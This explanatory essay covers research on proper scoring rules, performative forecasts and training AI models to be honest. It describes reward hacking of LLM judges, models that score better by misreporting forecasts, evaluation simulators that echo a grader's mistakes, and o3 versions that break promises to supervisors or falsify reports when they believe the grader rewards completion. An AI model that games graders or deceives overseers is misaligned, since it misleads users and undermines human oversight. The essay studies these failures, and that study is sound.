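Developers more often ask a language model to grade a text directly. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, August 2026) compared these model judges with other methods on peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. The judges' scores agreed best with human ratings. But when the researchers altered texts without adding information, for example by rephrasing them or making every claim more extreme, the scores rose significantly in 18 to 26 of 30 tests, depending on the judge. None of the four judges is a current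 model, so newer ones may do better.

Xu and colleagues' best alternative splits a reference text into statements and asks a language model whether the candidate text supports them. It then subtracts the candidate's support for statements from an unrelated reference, so generic remarks gain nothing. None of the 30 manipulations raised its scores significantly. One model that had been easy to manipulate as a judge was robust when used this way, so the improvement came from the method. However, the new measure agreed less well with human ratings than the judges did, and Xu and colleagues tested a fixed list of tricks, so a model in training might find others that work.

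This measure estimates mutual information, which is how much one text reveals about another, and it isn't a proper scoring rule. Rewriting a text without consulting the reference, such as by adding padding or spin, can't increase the true mutual information, though it can raise an imperfect estimate of it. This guarantee doesn't establish that a writer scores best by expressing her actual credences.

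### Omission, emphasis and misleading truths

A score that grades each statement misses half-truths, such as praise for a fund's returns that leaves out its high risk. This can make a model look better than it is. In Band and colleagues' biographies, the model's claims were more often correct partly because more of them were imprecise, such as the claim that an engineer had a profound impact on racing cars.

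Lists of points handle omissions better. Under the peer-grading rule, a student who knows that the base case is missing and doesn't mention it gets 0.5 instead of 1. If she knows that it is present, she loses only 0.125 by not saying so, so the rule penalizes omitting the more surprising fact more heavily. But it can't penalize the omission of anything the instructor never mentioned. Xu and colleagues' measure reliably gave lower scores when they deleted every other sentence. But on three datasets, one of summaries and two of answers to questions, it failed to mark down fluent texts written from partial information, such as a summary based only on a news story's headline and opening paragraph. Some judges gave such texts higher scores than the originals.

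Emphasis is harder to grade. An adviser can put the returns in the first sentence and the risk in the last, or the reverse, and a list of her points will come out the same. A score based on a reader's forecasts can detect the difference, but only if the reader is as easily swayed as real people are. A simulated reader that carefully extracts every probability from the paragraph would make the same forecasts either way.

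Scoring a reader's forecasts is also the most promising way to catch statements that are true but misleading. Suppose a model writes only true sentences about the fund, and has credence 0.9 that the fund once lost a third of its value in a year. If it writes only about the returns, a reader might give that loss a probability of 0.2, and the model's expected log loss is 1.47. If it conveys what it believes, so that the reader's probability is 0.9, its expected log loss is 0.33.

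This works only if somebody asks the reader about past losses. Band and colleagues asked one question per paragraph, taken from a trivia dataset. If one question in a hundred concerned past losses, the average penalty for leaving them out would be about 0.01 per paragraph, and a slight preference among raters for cheerful advice could outweigh that. If no question concerned them, there would be no penalty. The choice of questions therefore matters for prose in the same way as the weights on thresholds matter for a probability. Choosing questions is harder because thresholds all lie between 0 and 1, whereas nobody has a complete list of what a reader might need to know.

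## Can a model gain accuracy by reporting what it does not believe?

Premise 3 of the argument for honest models is that the report does not change the outcome. Philosophers have tested accuracy-first epistemology on cases where a person's credences affect what happens, and in some of these cases the person would become more accurate by believing something she can see is false. A forecaster whose readers act on the forecast can be similarly tempted to report what she does not believe.

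### The Garden of Epistemic Imps

In 2013 Hilary Greaves described a thought experiment in which Emily, walking through the Garden of Epistemic Imps, sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is y, each of the ten will come out to play with a chance of 1 − y/2. Emily knows all this, and for each of the ten, she sets her credence that the child will come out equal to that chance.

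| Credence in the child she sees | Credence in each of the other ten | Loss on the first | Expected loss on the ten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.875 | 2.125 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If Emily is certain that the child is there, ten other propositions each have a chance of 0.5, but if she denies it, she is completely wrong about the child and completely right about the other ten. Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, give her expected Brier loss as 1 + 3y − 1.5y², where y is her credence that the child is there. This loss increases throughout the range from y = 0 to y = 1. Strict propriety doesn't prevent this, because it holds the chances fixed, and here they depend on her credence.

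A training loss summed over examples permits the same trade. Suppose a navigation app forecasts whether each of eleven roads will be jammed, and it has conclusive evidence that the first will be clear. If it reports this, each of the other ten has an even chance of jamming, and its expected total loss is at least 2.5. If it instead reports that the first road will certainly be jammed, drivers move to the other ten and all of them jam, so the app can lose 1 on the first road and nothing on the rest. The false report therefore scores better if training adds up the eleven losses and lets the forecasts affect the traffic.

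Neural networks also trade accuracy on one statement for accuracy on others without influencing the world. If a small model can't tell eleven statements apart, and ten are true, it gets the lowest total loss by giving each a probability of 10/11, although this is badly wrong for the false one. This trade no longer lowers the loss once the model learns to recognize the false statement, but the app keeps gaining accuracy from its false report however much it knows, because that report makes the other ten roads predictable.

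### Trading one belief against another

Selim Berker objects to such trades in principle. He holds that whether a belief is justified does not depend on whether holding it promotes true beliefs about other matters. Critics of utilitarianism complain that it sacrifices one person to benefit others, and Berker makes a parallel complaint about theories that sacrifice one proposition for others.

Joyce and Weatherson (2019), in *Accuracy and the Imps*, reply that the accuracy argument for coherence needs trades of this kind. The farmer with credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain reduces her total loss by moving to 0.6 and 0.4. But the move makes her credence in rain less accurate if it rains, and her credence in no rain less accurate if it doesn't. She doesn't know which of the two she is making worse, but Joyce and Weatherson don't think that helps Berker, since not knowing who the victim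 will be is no defense for harming someone for the greater good. They conclude that his principle is too strong, because it would protect incoherent credences. Anyone who already doubted the dominance argument could accept that consequence.

A developer could apply something like Berker's principle without settling the dispute. When adjusting the app's forecast for the first road, the training algorithm could count only the loss on that road. The false report would then have a loss of 1 and the true report a loss of 0. This removes the incentive to make the false report in the traffic example, but it would not help when a forecast affects the outcome it predicts.

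Joyce and Weatherson also argue that taking the bribe lowers even Emily's total accuracy. Someone with credences about eleven children is committed to credences about every combination of claims about them, such as "the first child is here and the second will come out". If Emily takes the bribe, she is certain of one complete description of the garden, and it is false. She is then as wrong as possible about half of all the propositions that can be built from the eleven basic claims. Joyce and Weatherson prove that, for coherent credences, the Brier score gives the same ranking whether it is applied to all these propositions or only to the 2,048 complete descriptions. On the complete descriptions, her summed loss is just under 1 if she believes what she sees and 2 if she takes the bribe.

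An example from Joyce and Weatherson gives an independent reason to score combinations. One forecaster says there is no chance of rain on any day that week. Another is sure that a single storm will come, with a 75% chance of Wednesday and a 25% chance of Thursday. The storm comes on Thursday. Scored day by day, the first forecaster loses 1 point and the second loses 1.125, although only the second knew that there would be a storm.

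Scoring combinations doesn't stop every bribe, as Joyce and Weatherson acknowledge. Their proof covers a person who becomes certain of a false complete description. In their example of a bribe that still works, someone can raise a credence from 0.9, which matches the chance, to 0.91, and in return becomes certain of a truth she had been undecided about. A partial bribe works even in Emily's garden. If she lowers her credence in the child she sees to 0.4, her expected loss over the complete descriptions is 0.994, compared with 0.999 if she keeps it at 1. An optimizer that could detect this tiny gain would lower the credence.

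The remedy also requires a model to report many probabilities. Eleven yes/no statements have 2,048 complete descriptions, and sixty have more than a billion billion. A developer could ask for the probabilities of only a sample of these combinations, but that would reduce the gain from bribes without eliminating it.

### Credences that change their own truth

In other cases, a credence in a statement affects whether the statement is true. Michael Caie used such cases to argue that it can be rational to have incoherent credences. In *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, Carr adapts his argument to a yoga student who learns that she will manage a handstand if and only if her credence in success is at most 0.5.

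Her best coherent credences are 0.5 in success and 0.5 in failure. She then succeeds, and her Brier loss is 0.5. If she instead has credence 0.5 in success and 0 in failure, she still succeeds, and her loss is only 0.25. By the dominance theorem, if the outcome stays fixed, credences of 0.75 in success and 0.25 in failure are more accurate than this incoherent pair whether or not she succeeds. But if she adopted them, she would fall over, and her loss would be 1.125.

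Carr thinks a friendlier version of the example is more revealing. In it, the student's chance of success will equal her credence that she will succeed. If she is certain she will succeed, she will, and if she is certain she will fail, she will fail. Either certainty is perfectly accurate, while a credence of 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.25, so someone who aimed at accuracy would have to pick one of the certainties. Yet the teacher's information favors success no more than failure, and it would be odd if the evidence supported complete confidence in either one and nothing in between. Carr concludes that believing what the evidence supports and aiming at accuracy are different goals. Berker has a similar case, in which a patient will recover if she believes she will, though 80% of people with her illness do not recover.

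The standard theorems avoid Carr's result because they calculate expected accuracy in an unusual way. If the student starts with credence 0.5, the theorems' formula gives credence 1 an expected loss of 0.5, since it counts the possibility that she has credence 1 and falls over, which she knows won't happen. The formula measures how close the number 1 is to the truth in situations where she doesn't have that credence. Carr prefers formulas like this one to the alternatives, because the credences they recommend fit the evidence, but argues that they can't be justified by saying that belief aims at accuracy. They would need another justification, which epistemic utility theorists haven't supplied.

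Konek and Levinstein separate the act of adopting a credence from the state of having it. An act is good to the extent that it changes the world in ways one wants, so taking the bribe is the best thing Emily can do if she cares only about accuracy. But they judge a belief by how well it fits the world as it is. Once Emily has taken the bribe, she is irrational because she knows that credences that acknowledge the child on the grass would be more accurate than her own.

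In their analogy, a man wants to give his partner a birthday present that matches her wishes. He could buy her socks and slip her a pill that makes her want socks. This would match the present to her wishes more reliably than paying attention to her would, but it wouldn't make him good at choosing presents.

Konek and Levinstein's view allows the student whose chance equals her credence to have any credence, since each one fits the world that results. It can also leave someone with no rational option. If a boss will promote Alice exactly when her credence in promotion is below one half, she should want to abandon whatever credence she has. Konek and Levinstein accept this result and hold the boss responsible for it.

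### Forecasts that move the event

A forecast can have the same kind of effect without any mind-reading. Suppose a newspaper publishes a model's probability r that shops will run out of flour next week. Some readers stock up when the number is high, so the chance of a shortage is 0.2 + 0.4r. The only accurate report is 1/3, because 0.2 + 0.4 × 1/3 = 1/3. The expected Brier loss is:

(0.2 + 0.4r)(1 − r)² + (0.8 − 0.4r)r² = 0.2 + 0.2r²

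| Report | Chance of a shortage afterwards | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.222 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.400 |

The best-scoring report is a 0% chance of a shortage, although the actual chance after that report is 20%. The model therefore misleads its readers, and does so knowingly to the extent that it can know anything. This report scores better than the accurate forecast of 33% because a shortage with a 20% chance is easier to predict than one with a 33% chance, and this advantage outweighs the penalty for misreporting.

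Whether training leads to this report depends on how the developer follows the gradient. One method is to publish forecasts, record the outcomes, and then adjust the model to fit them. The recorded outcomes stay fixed during the adjustment, so the slope of the expected loss is 2(r − chance), where r is the report, and training moves the report towards the chance. If the model first reports 0.8, the chance becomes 0.52. When the developer retrains it to report 0.52, the chance falls to 0.408, then to about 0.363 after another round, and the reports eventually settle at 1/3.

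The other method uses the same scoring rule but trains the model by reinforcement learning in the live newspaper. The developer tries various reports, waits to see what happens after each, and reinforces those that scored well. Low reports score better on average, partly because they affect what shoppers do, so the model's reports drift towards 0.

A developer can therefore apply Konek and Levinstein's distinction between states and acts, but only by choosing the training method, because nothing in the optimizer itself favors purely epistemic evaluation. Training on recorded outcomes scores a report by how well it fits the world as it was, while reinforcement learning on live outcomes scores the report as an act, by everything that follows from it.

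Carr's puzzle is also less troubling here than in philosophy. It is strange to ask how accurate a person's credence is in a world where she doesn't have it. But a developer with a fixed set of past events routinely does something very similar, comparing a model's output with an outcome that occurred before the model existed. Turtel and colleagues trained a model to forecast news events that had already happened, so the model could not improve its score by influencing those events. The developer can justify this procedure on the grounds that it tends to produce honest reports, without claiming that it makes the model as accurate as possible.

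This protection is easy to lose. Suppose a developer fits two models to recorded data, one of which reports 1/3 and the other 0, and keeps the one with the lower average loss when its forecasts are published in the newspaper. The accurate model's loss will be 0.222 and the other's 0.2, so the developer will keep the wrong one, even though neither model's training rewarded influence.

### How far the best report can stray

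*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies how inaccurate the best-scoring report can be. In the paper, a forecast is honest if it matches what the forecaster believes once the forecast is public, as 1/3 does in the flour example.

For a yes/no question, let G(r) be an honest forecaster's expected score when the chance is r. If she reports r and the chance becomes c(r), her expected score is G(r) + G′(r)(c(r) − r). Setting the slope of this to zero gives a condition that the best report must meet, unless it is at 0 or 1:

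r − c(r) = c′(r) × G′(r) ÷ G″(r)

Here c′(r) is the forecaster's influence, or how fast the chance changes with the report. G′ measures how much better she could score if the event became more likely, and G″ measures how heavily the rule penalizes misreports near r. The report equals the chance only if the forecaster has no influence at that point or G′ is zero there. For the Brier score, G′ is zero only at a report of one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the influence is drawn at random from a smooth enough distribution, the best report strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never accurate. They also show that for every strictly proper score, there are cases where only one report is accurate and a different report scores better.

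Their upper bound on the gap has the same form and covers any number of outcomes. For the Brier score on a yes/no question, it says that the gap is at most the influence times the distance of the report from one half. In the flour example this is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, exactly the gap between the report of 0 and the resulting chance. When the influence is less than 1, there is a single accurate report, and the best-scoring one can differ from it by at most:

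influence ÷ (1 − influence) × distance of the best report from one half

This gives 1/3 for the flour example, which again is exactly right. The log score does somewhat better. It rules out a report of 0. The best report under it is about 0.18, after which the chance is about 0.27.

In simulations with five possible outcomes, the bounds were usually much larger than the actual errors. Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random ways for a forecast to affect the outcome and found the best report under the Brier score in 948 of them. The straight-line distance between that report and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10 and exceeded about 0.14 in a quarter of cases. These examples were artificial, so we can learn little from them about how much influence real forecasts have.

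### Choosing a score that resists influence

For yes/no questions, the formula suggests shrinking the gap by choosing a score that makes G′/G″ small everywhere. If G(r) is e^(Kr), the ratio is 1/K, so a large enough K makes the gap as small as we like. In the flour example, the best report with K = 40 is 0.35, and the chance after that report is 0.34.

This score penalizes misreports far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. With K = 40, the penalty for a misreport of a given size is nearly 800 times as large when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score with such a guarantee has this defect, and that the defect grows exponentially as the permitted gap shrinks. A model trained on such a score might forecast very badly wherever the penalties are small. Turtel and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem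 with a score that put almost no weight on low probabilities.

The remedy fails for three or more outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if the developer knows only a limit on how strongly a forecast can affect the outcome, no proper score can make the gap arbitrarily small for every possible effect within that limit. When the effect is small, the unavoidable error is at least proportional to its strength. Most interesting forecasts have more than two possible outcomes, and a chatbot's answer has far more.

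A developer who knew exactly how readers respond to forecasts could design a score that rewards the accurate one. In the flour example, the developer could add 1/3 to the score whenever a shortage occurs. The score would remain strictly proper, and the best report would become 1/3, the accurate forecast. But the developer must already know that forecast to choose how much to add. In 2022, Alan Chan designed scores for yes/no questions that remove the incentive to manipulate, but only for particular kinds of influence.

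Accuracy isn't always enough, either. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. If the forecast is r, the chance of a run is:

r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9)

Reports of 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate, because each makes the chance of a run equal to the number reported. The 10% and 90% reports have the same expected Brier loss, 0.09, so the score gives the model no reason to prefer calm to panic. If the model may report any probability, it gets the lowest expected loss by reporting that a run is certain. The chance of a run is then about 95%, and the expected loss is 0.054.

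Repeatedly fitting the model to recorded outcomes would move its report to 10% if the first report was below 60%, and to 90% if it was above. The model wouldn't be choosing between the two to improve its score. Oesterheld and colleagues see this as the advantage of this kind of training, though the depositors might still prefer that somebody chose between them.

### Forecasts about what would happen

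A similar problem arises when a decision-maker uses forecasts of what would happen under each option to pick one, as Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm pointed out in 2010. Suppose a hospital asks a model for the chance that each of two treatments will work, and then uses the one with the higher figure. Treatment A works half the time and treatment B a tenth of the time. If the model reports both chances honestly, the hospital uses A, and the expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the model reports 0 for A and 0.1 for B, the hospital uses B, and the expected loss is 0.09. The hospital never discovers that the forecast for A was false, because it doesn't use A.

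The hospital could sometimes choose at random, so that every forecast has some chance of being tested, but then it would knowingly give some patients the worse treatment. In 2025 Rubi Hudson, who co-wrote the paper with Oesterheld, proposed a different solution. Two forecasters compete, and each is rewarded with its own score minus the other's. If both have the same information and one reports honestly, the other can't expect to outscore it whichever treatment the hospital uses, so it gains nothing by steering the choice. If one falsely reports 0 for treatment A, the other can report 0.5, get A chosen, and expect to outscore it by 0.25.

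The competition removes the incentive to favor predictable options because an easy question improves both scores equally. It applies to reports that matter because they inform a choice between options. It would not by itself determine which of several accurate bank forecasts the newspaper should publish.

### Training without consequences

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* proposes to deal with the influence of forecasts on outcomes by controlling the training process instead of the score. The Scientist AI Predictor would learn from a fixed dataset, and nothing in its training would depend on what happened after anyone used its forecasts. This constraint, which the paper calls consequence-invariant training, rules out both reinforcement learning on live outcomes and choosing between saved versions of the model by how well they do once deployed. If the developers later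 observe the effects of a forecast, they may add them to the dataset for a future training run, as ordinary facts to explain.

The design treats publishing a forecast as an action, and the Predictor is still supposed to forecast the effects of each possible report. For the flour forecast, it would estimate a 20% chance of a shortage after a report of 0 and a 60% chance after a report of 1. A separate program, the Scaffold, could then calculate that a report of 1/3 would come true. When several reports would come true, as with the bank, the Scaffold chooses between them by explicit rules that people can inspect. When none would, as with Alice's promotion, it can look for the one with the smallest gap. The system still has to choose how to affect the world, but code makes that choice instead of the trained network.

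Another component, the Guardrail, uses the Predictor to estimate whether releasing an answer would cause a specified harm. If releasing the answer would raise the odds of that harm too much compared with staying silent, the system withholds it.

This creates an obvious worry. If the Predictor had a hidden aim, it could underestimate the harm of whatever served that aim. The paper's main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, defined as one whose use behind the Guardrail would make a given harm more likely than some threshold allows. At every step of training:

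probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R and C are defined by sorting all possible Predictors into bands by training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when Predictors are drawn from the random distribution that training starts from. C is the most by which training can multiply the share in a band. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

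The theorem is little more than multiplication, so the argument depends on the reasons for thinking that C and R are small. The case for a small R is that serious harm would take many mutually consistent false reassurances over many queries, and few Predictors would make just those errors by chance. The case for a small C is that consequence-invariant training never rewards a Predictor for bringing about a particular outcome, so it would favor dangerous Predictors only by accident. The argument also assumes that nobody has picked the data or the prior probabilities to steer the result.

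Nobody has measured either number, and a skeptic has good reason to ask for more evidence. Training is extremely good at finding rare networks, since almost no random network predicts anything well. Sorting Predictors by loss is meant to allow for this. But a network trained on human writing has to model people who scheme and deceive, so it may contain much of the machinery that a dangerous Predictor would need. If that machinery helps with prediction, training could favor it even if the consequences of predictions never affect training. The paper treats this as a possible accidental correlation and includes it in C, which is a fair way to state the assumption but doesn't show that C is small.

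The paper argues that a capable predictor need not learn to influence what it predicts, because predicting effects is different from being selected for producing them, and only such selection would push the system towards influence. It concedes that the network might contain beliefs that it can't express as statements, so the problem of finding out what a model really believes is only partly solved. It also concedes that exact Bayesian calculation is impossible at this scale, and recommends wide safety margins and frequent abstention.

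Even if C and R are small, the bound covers only harm from aims that arise within a single Predictor. It doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse, hostile prompts, interactions between several Predictors, or agents built on top of one. It also measures danger using the probabilities that the data support, and those probabilities may be wrong. For example, an honest Predictor could approve a toxic chemical if nothing in the dataset suggests that it is toxic.

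The design exists mainly as a list of requirements. The paper doesn't provide a finished method for sorting source material into observed facts and things people have said, and the Predictor would not start from an existing pretrained language model. A company would also find it hard to keep deployment results from influencing which Predictor it builds next, because customers would notice which versions served them well and the company would want to make more of those.

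## Does the best-scoring model report its own beliefs?

Premise 5 of the argument for honest models is that a trained model bases its reports on its own credences. A paid forecaster does this because she works out which report has the highest expected payment. Training only reinforces whatever produced high-scoring outputs, so Premise 5 assumes that reinforcement leads the model to do something similar.

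### Choosing a report and surviving selection

Suppose 70% of the brown mushrooms in a dataset are edible, and two models both report 0.7 for each of them. The first model reports its credence that the mushroom is edible, which is 0.7. The second writes 0.7 after the word "brown", regardless of what it believes about the mushroom. Any scoring rule gives the two models the same score on every example, so training on that score does not favor the first.

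Immodesty can be read as a fact about choice or as a fact about selection. On the first reading, a model will report its credences, even on subjects its training never covered, if it meets three demanding conditions: its credences are coherent, it chooses reports to maximize its expected score, and it expects the score to depend on the truth. On the second reading, immodesty implies only that the best-scoring outputs match the frequencies on examples like those in training, and they may not match elsewhere.

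*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) develops the selection reading. A computation inside the model gains influence when the behavior it causes earns reward, so very different motives can do equally well. A model might give calibrated answers because it wants reward, because it wants developers to deploy it so that it can pursue some later goal, or because it has a collection of habits that each work in their own setting. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that motives that produce almost identical behavior in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment. It also acknowledges that the account leaves out how an AI's motives might change when it reflects on them.

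Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give selection an exact form, which turns out to be an equation that George Price published in evolutionary biology in 1970. For any trait that one can read off an answer, a training step changes its average level by:

covariance of the trait with (new probability of the answer ÷ old probability)

If half of a model's answers agree with the user, and a training step makes those answers 1.2 times as probable and the rest 0.8 times as probable, agreement rises from 50% to 60%. The increase equals the covariance between agreement and these multipliers, which is 0.1. Agreement can rise this way even if it isn't part of the reward, as long as it is more common among the answers that training reinforces.

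To see this in a language model, Soubki and colleagues trained a very small one, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint from "another person", and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They varied how often the hints were right, did three training runs at each level, and tested the models with wrong hints. When 10% or 25% of the training hints had been right, the models ignored wrong hints. When half had been right, one of the three models followed almost every wrong hint, and two of the three did at both 75% and 90%.

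Without hints, the same small model learned to answer 99% of the test questions correctly, so it could do the arithmetic. A model that follows every hint can't be right more often than the hints are. Some runs therefore ended with a policy that scored worse than doing the sums, which means training didn't always produce the best-scoring model. Presumably, following hints raised the score before the model had learned to calculate.

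### Code with a hidden fault

Suppose, though, that training does find a policy with the best possible score. We still need to know whether that policy is honest. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) posed this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). In their example, a model predicts what security cameras will show after various actions. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that they showed happy people whatever was really happening. The model must in some sense know about the tampering to predict the footage, and the problem is to train it to tell us.

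Friedl and colleagues distinguish truthful answers from honest ones using causal influence diagrams, networks of cause and effect that also include an agent's decisions and rewards. They use one diagram of the world to determine whether an answer is truthful, and another of the agent's beliefs about the world to determine whether it is honest.

Their examples of the difference between honesty and truthfulness come from football. A referee who can't see whether a player is offside trusts his linesmen, who are right 99% of the time, and repeats one of their rare mistakes. He is honest but lacks the information to be truthful. Another referee has linesmen who are always right, but he thinks somebody has bribed them and overrules a correct call. He is also honest, but he lacks an accurate picture of the world.

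Honesty and truthfulness coincide when the agent's observations leave only one answer with any real probability and the agent is capable enough. For this result, Friedl and colleagues rely on Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt's earlier theorem that any agent making nearly the best decisions under every change to its environment must have a nearly accurate causal model of that environment. Once the model is accurate enough to give the true answer a probability above one half, the agent's best guess is always true. The theorem applies only where the agent's answer affects nothing but its own reward (Premise 3).

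Rewarding a capable, well-informed model for true answers amounts to rewarding it for honest ones, but the reward comes from an evaluator that may be wrong about which answers are true. In the paper's main example, a model labels pieces of code as correct or faulty after training on a human engineer's labels. Some faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice.

| Code | Engineer's label | Honest model | Evaluation simulator |
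|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Obvious fault | Faulty | Faulty | Faulty |
| Subtle fault | Correct | Faulty | Correct |

An evaluation simulator gives the answer its evaluator would judge to be true, regardless of what it believes. If the training data include subtle faults, an honest model loses a point on each one. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in this case, every model that does as well as possible in training is an evaluation simulator.

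This result requires that the model can predict, from what it sees, which code the engineer will mislabel. Random mistakes do less damage. Suppose she gives the wrong label 10% of the time at random, and the model has credence 0.8 that some code is correct. The probability that she labels it correct is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. "Correct" is still the best answer, so right-or-wrong grading still favors honesty. But if the developer asks for a probability and applies a proper score, the best report is 0.74 instead of 0.8. A developer who knows the error rate can recover the credence by subtracting 0.1 and dividing by 0.8, but no similar correction works when the mistakes follow a pattern that only the model has learned.

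The second result gives the paper its title. A developer could leave every subtle fault out of the training data, so that the engineer's labels are perfect. Honest models and evaluation simulators then give the same answers and earn the same reward throughout training. They differ only later, when someone asks about code with a subtle fault. If training doesn't favor either of two models that do equally well, it may produce either one, so even perfect labels don't guarantee an honest model.

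A model can be an evaluation simulator without having goals or influencing anyone, so training that ignores the downstream effects of forecasts doesn't rule one out. Friedl and colleagues say their results also cover non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI.

### What the score leaves open

Friedl and colleagues distinguish their problem from the one that proper scores solve. The designer of a payment scheme takes a person's desires as given and makes honesty the best way to satisfy them. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, for example, everyone does best by bidding what the object is worth to them. But this works only because the winner receives the object. A chatbot in use gets no reward for an honest answer, so its developers need training to give it aims that keep it honest without one.

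They also point out that proper scores grade a whole set of probabilities, whereas chatbots mostly make flat assertions. Asking for probabilities doesn't get around the impossibility result, because strict propriety settles which number to report for a given event, but not which event the number is about. Suppose a model has credence 0.9 that some code in the training data is correct. If the engineer never errs on such code, the probability that she will pass it is also 0.9. An honest model and an evaluation simulator both report 0.9 and expect a Brier loss of 0.09. On code with a subtle fault, the honest model might report 0.02 and the simulator 0.97.

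Friedl and colleagues cite a theorem by the statistician Claudio Heinrich to say that no scoring rule elicits a forecaster's single most probable value, which they count as the honest answer. But the theorem is about quantities that vary continuously, such as temperature. When a question has a fixed list of answers, right-or-wrong grading does favor the most probable one. Friedl and colleagues argue elsewhere that a referee who is rewarded for each correct call does best to make the call he thinks most likely. A lack of suitable scores therefore doesn't explain the obstacle to honesty in the code example.

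### Is training indifferent?

The impossibility result assumes that training is indifferent between equally capable models, which is formally defined to mean that, *for all the developers know*, the algorithm may output either one. So the theorem is partly about the developers' ignorance. It shows that they can't be certain of getting an honest model if they can't rule out getting one that isn't honest. This is hard to dispute, but the theorem doesn't estimate how likely the second outcome is.

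Real training surely favors some solutions for reasons the score doesn't capture, because it starts from a particular network and reaches some solutions more easily than others. One could argue that honesty is the simpler solution, because an evaluation simulator has to work out both what the code does and what the engineer will miss. One could reply that pretraining has already made the model very good at predicting what people write, so the simulator may need to learn little more. Both arguments seem reasonable, but neither is worth much without evidence about how networks learn. A reader of Mallen and Shlegeris's post made a similar objection to the argument that scheming is likely because so many possible goals would lead to it, which is that counting the possibilities proves nothing until someone shows which ones training tends to find.

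Some evidence comes from *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the same training 20 times. Each run trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a puzzle in which it had to combine four numbers to reach a target. The reward depended only on whether the model solved the puzzle, not on whether it admitted failing. Every run began with a model that admitted about 68% of its failures.

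| | Lowest of 20 runs | Highest of 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 34% | 49% |
| Failures admitted | 26% | 90% |

Ten runs ended with more admissions than the starting model and ten with fewer, so the reward didn't consistently raise or lower admissions. Tiny differences changed the result. When Feng and colleagues split the same batches of data into different portions, which changes only the rounding of the arithmetic, the share of failures admitted ranged from 19% to 85%. They also restored one half-trained model ten times and changed only the randomness in the rest of its training. The ten copies ended up admitting between 11% and 88% of their failures.

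This is close to what indifference would look like in practice. Two developers with the same data, reward and starting model could get models with similar scores that differ greatly in candor. The models are small, though, and larger ones gave less clear-cut results. When Feng and colleagues simply asked a 32-billion-parameter model to report its failures, the rate of admissions varied a great deal, but so did the share of puzzles solved. A model that doesn't report a failure may also not have noticed it, in which case it isn't concealing a belief.

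Feng and colleagues also show that developers can make the results of training less arbitrary. When they taught a model to say "Thanks for the question" without any rule about when to say it, the phrase's frequency after further training ranged from 0 to 90% across runs. When they tied the phrase to a marker in the prompt, the model followed the rule perfectly to the end in 19 of 20 runs. For admissions of failure, they added a penalty for drifting away from the starting model on failed attempts. This made the runs much more alike, but the smallest models became somewhat worse at solving puzzles. The penalty can only preserve honesty that the starting model already has, and it doesn't help when nobody can tell that the model has failed.

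Developers might also be able to predict some failures before training. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) offers a way to check whether a reward for verifiable answers will teach a model to make claims it can't support, and a training schedule that avoids this. The experiments used small models on a synthetic task, programming and grade-school mathematics, so we don't yet know whether the check works for large models or open-ended questions.

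### When the grader and the user want different things

If a model does what its grader rewards only because its developers want the same thing, its behavior should change once it believes that the grader rewards something the developers don't want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used this idea to test models from Apollo Research's collaboration with OpenAI. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behavior.

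Højmark and colleagues trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, until the models acted as though the claims in them were true. Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt works less well, because the model may disbelieve the claim or recognize a test. The researchers made two copies of each model. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones, and in the other copy's documents the preferences were swapped. The difference between the copies' behavior shows whose preference influences the model more. Describing both preferences matters because a model that learns only what the grader likes might assume that users like it too.

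They first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, although a model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests. They then applied it to four successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership or the law. When the conflict was between two parties other than the grader, the results changed comparatively little from version to version.

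For honesty, some documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and others said the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and it could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
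|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report, showed the same pattern. The late version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so an ordinary evaluation with an obvious grader could have made it look like an improvement.

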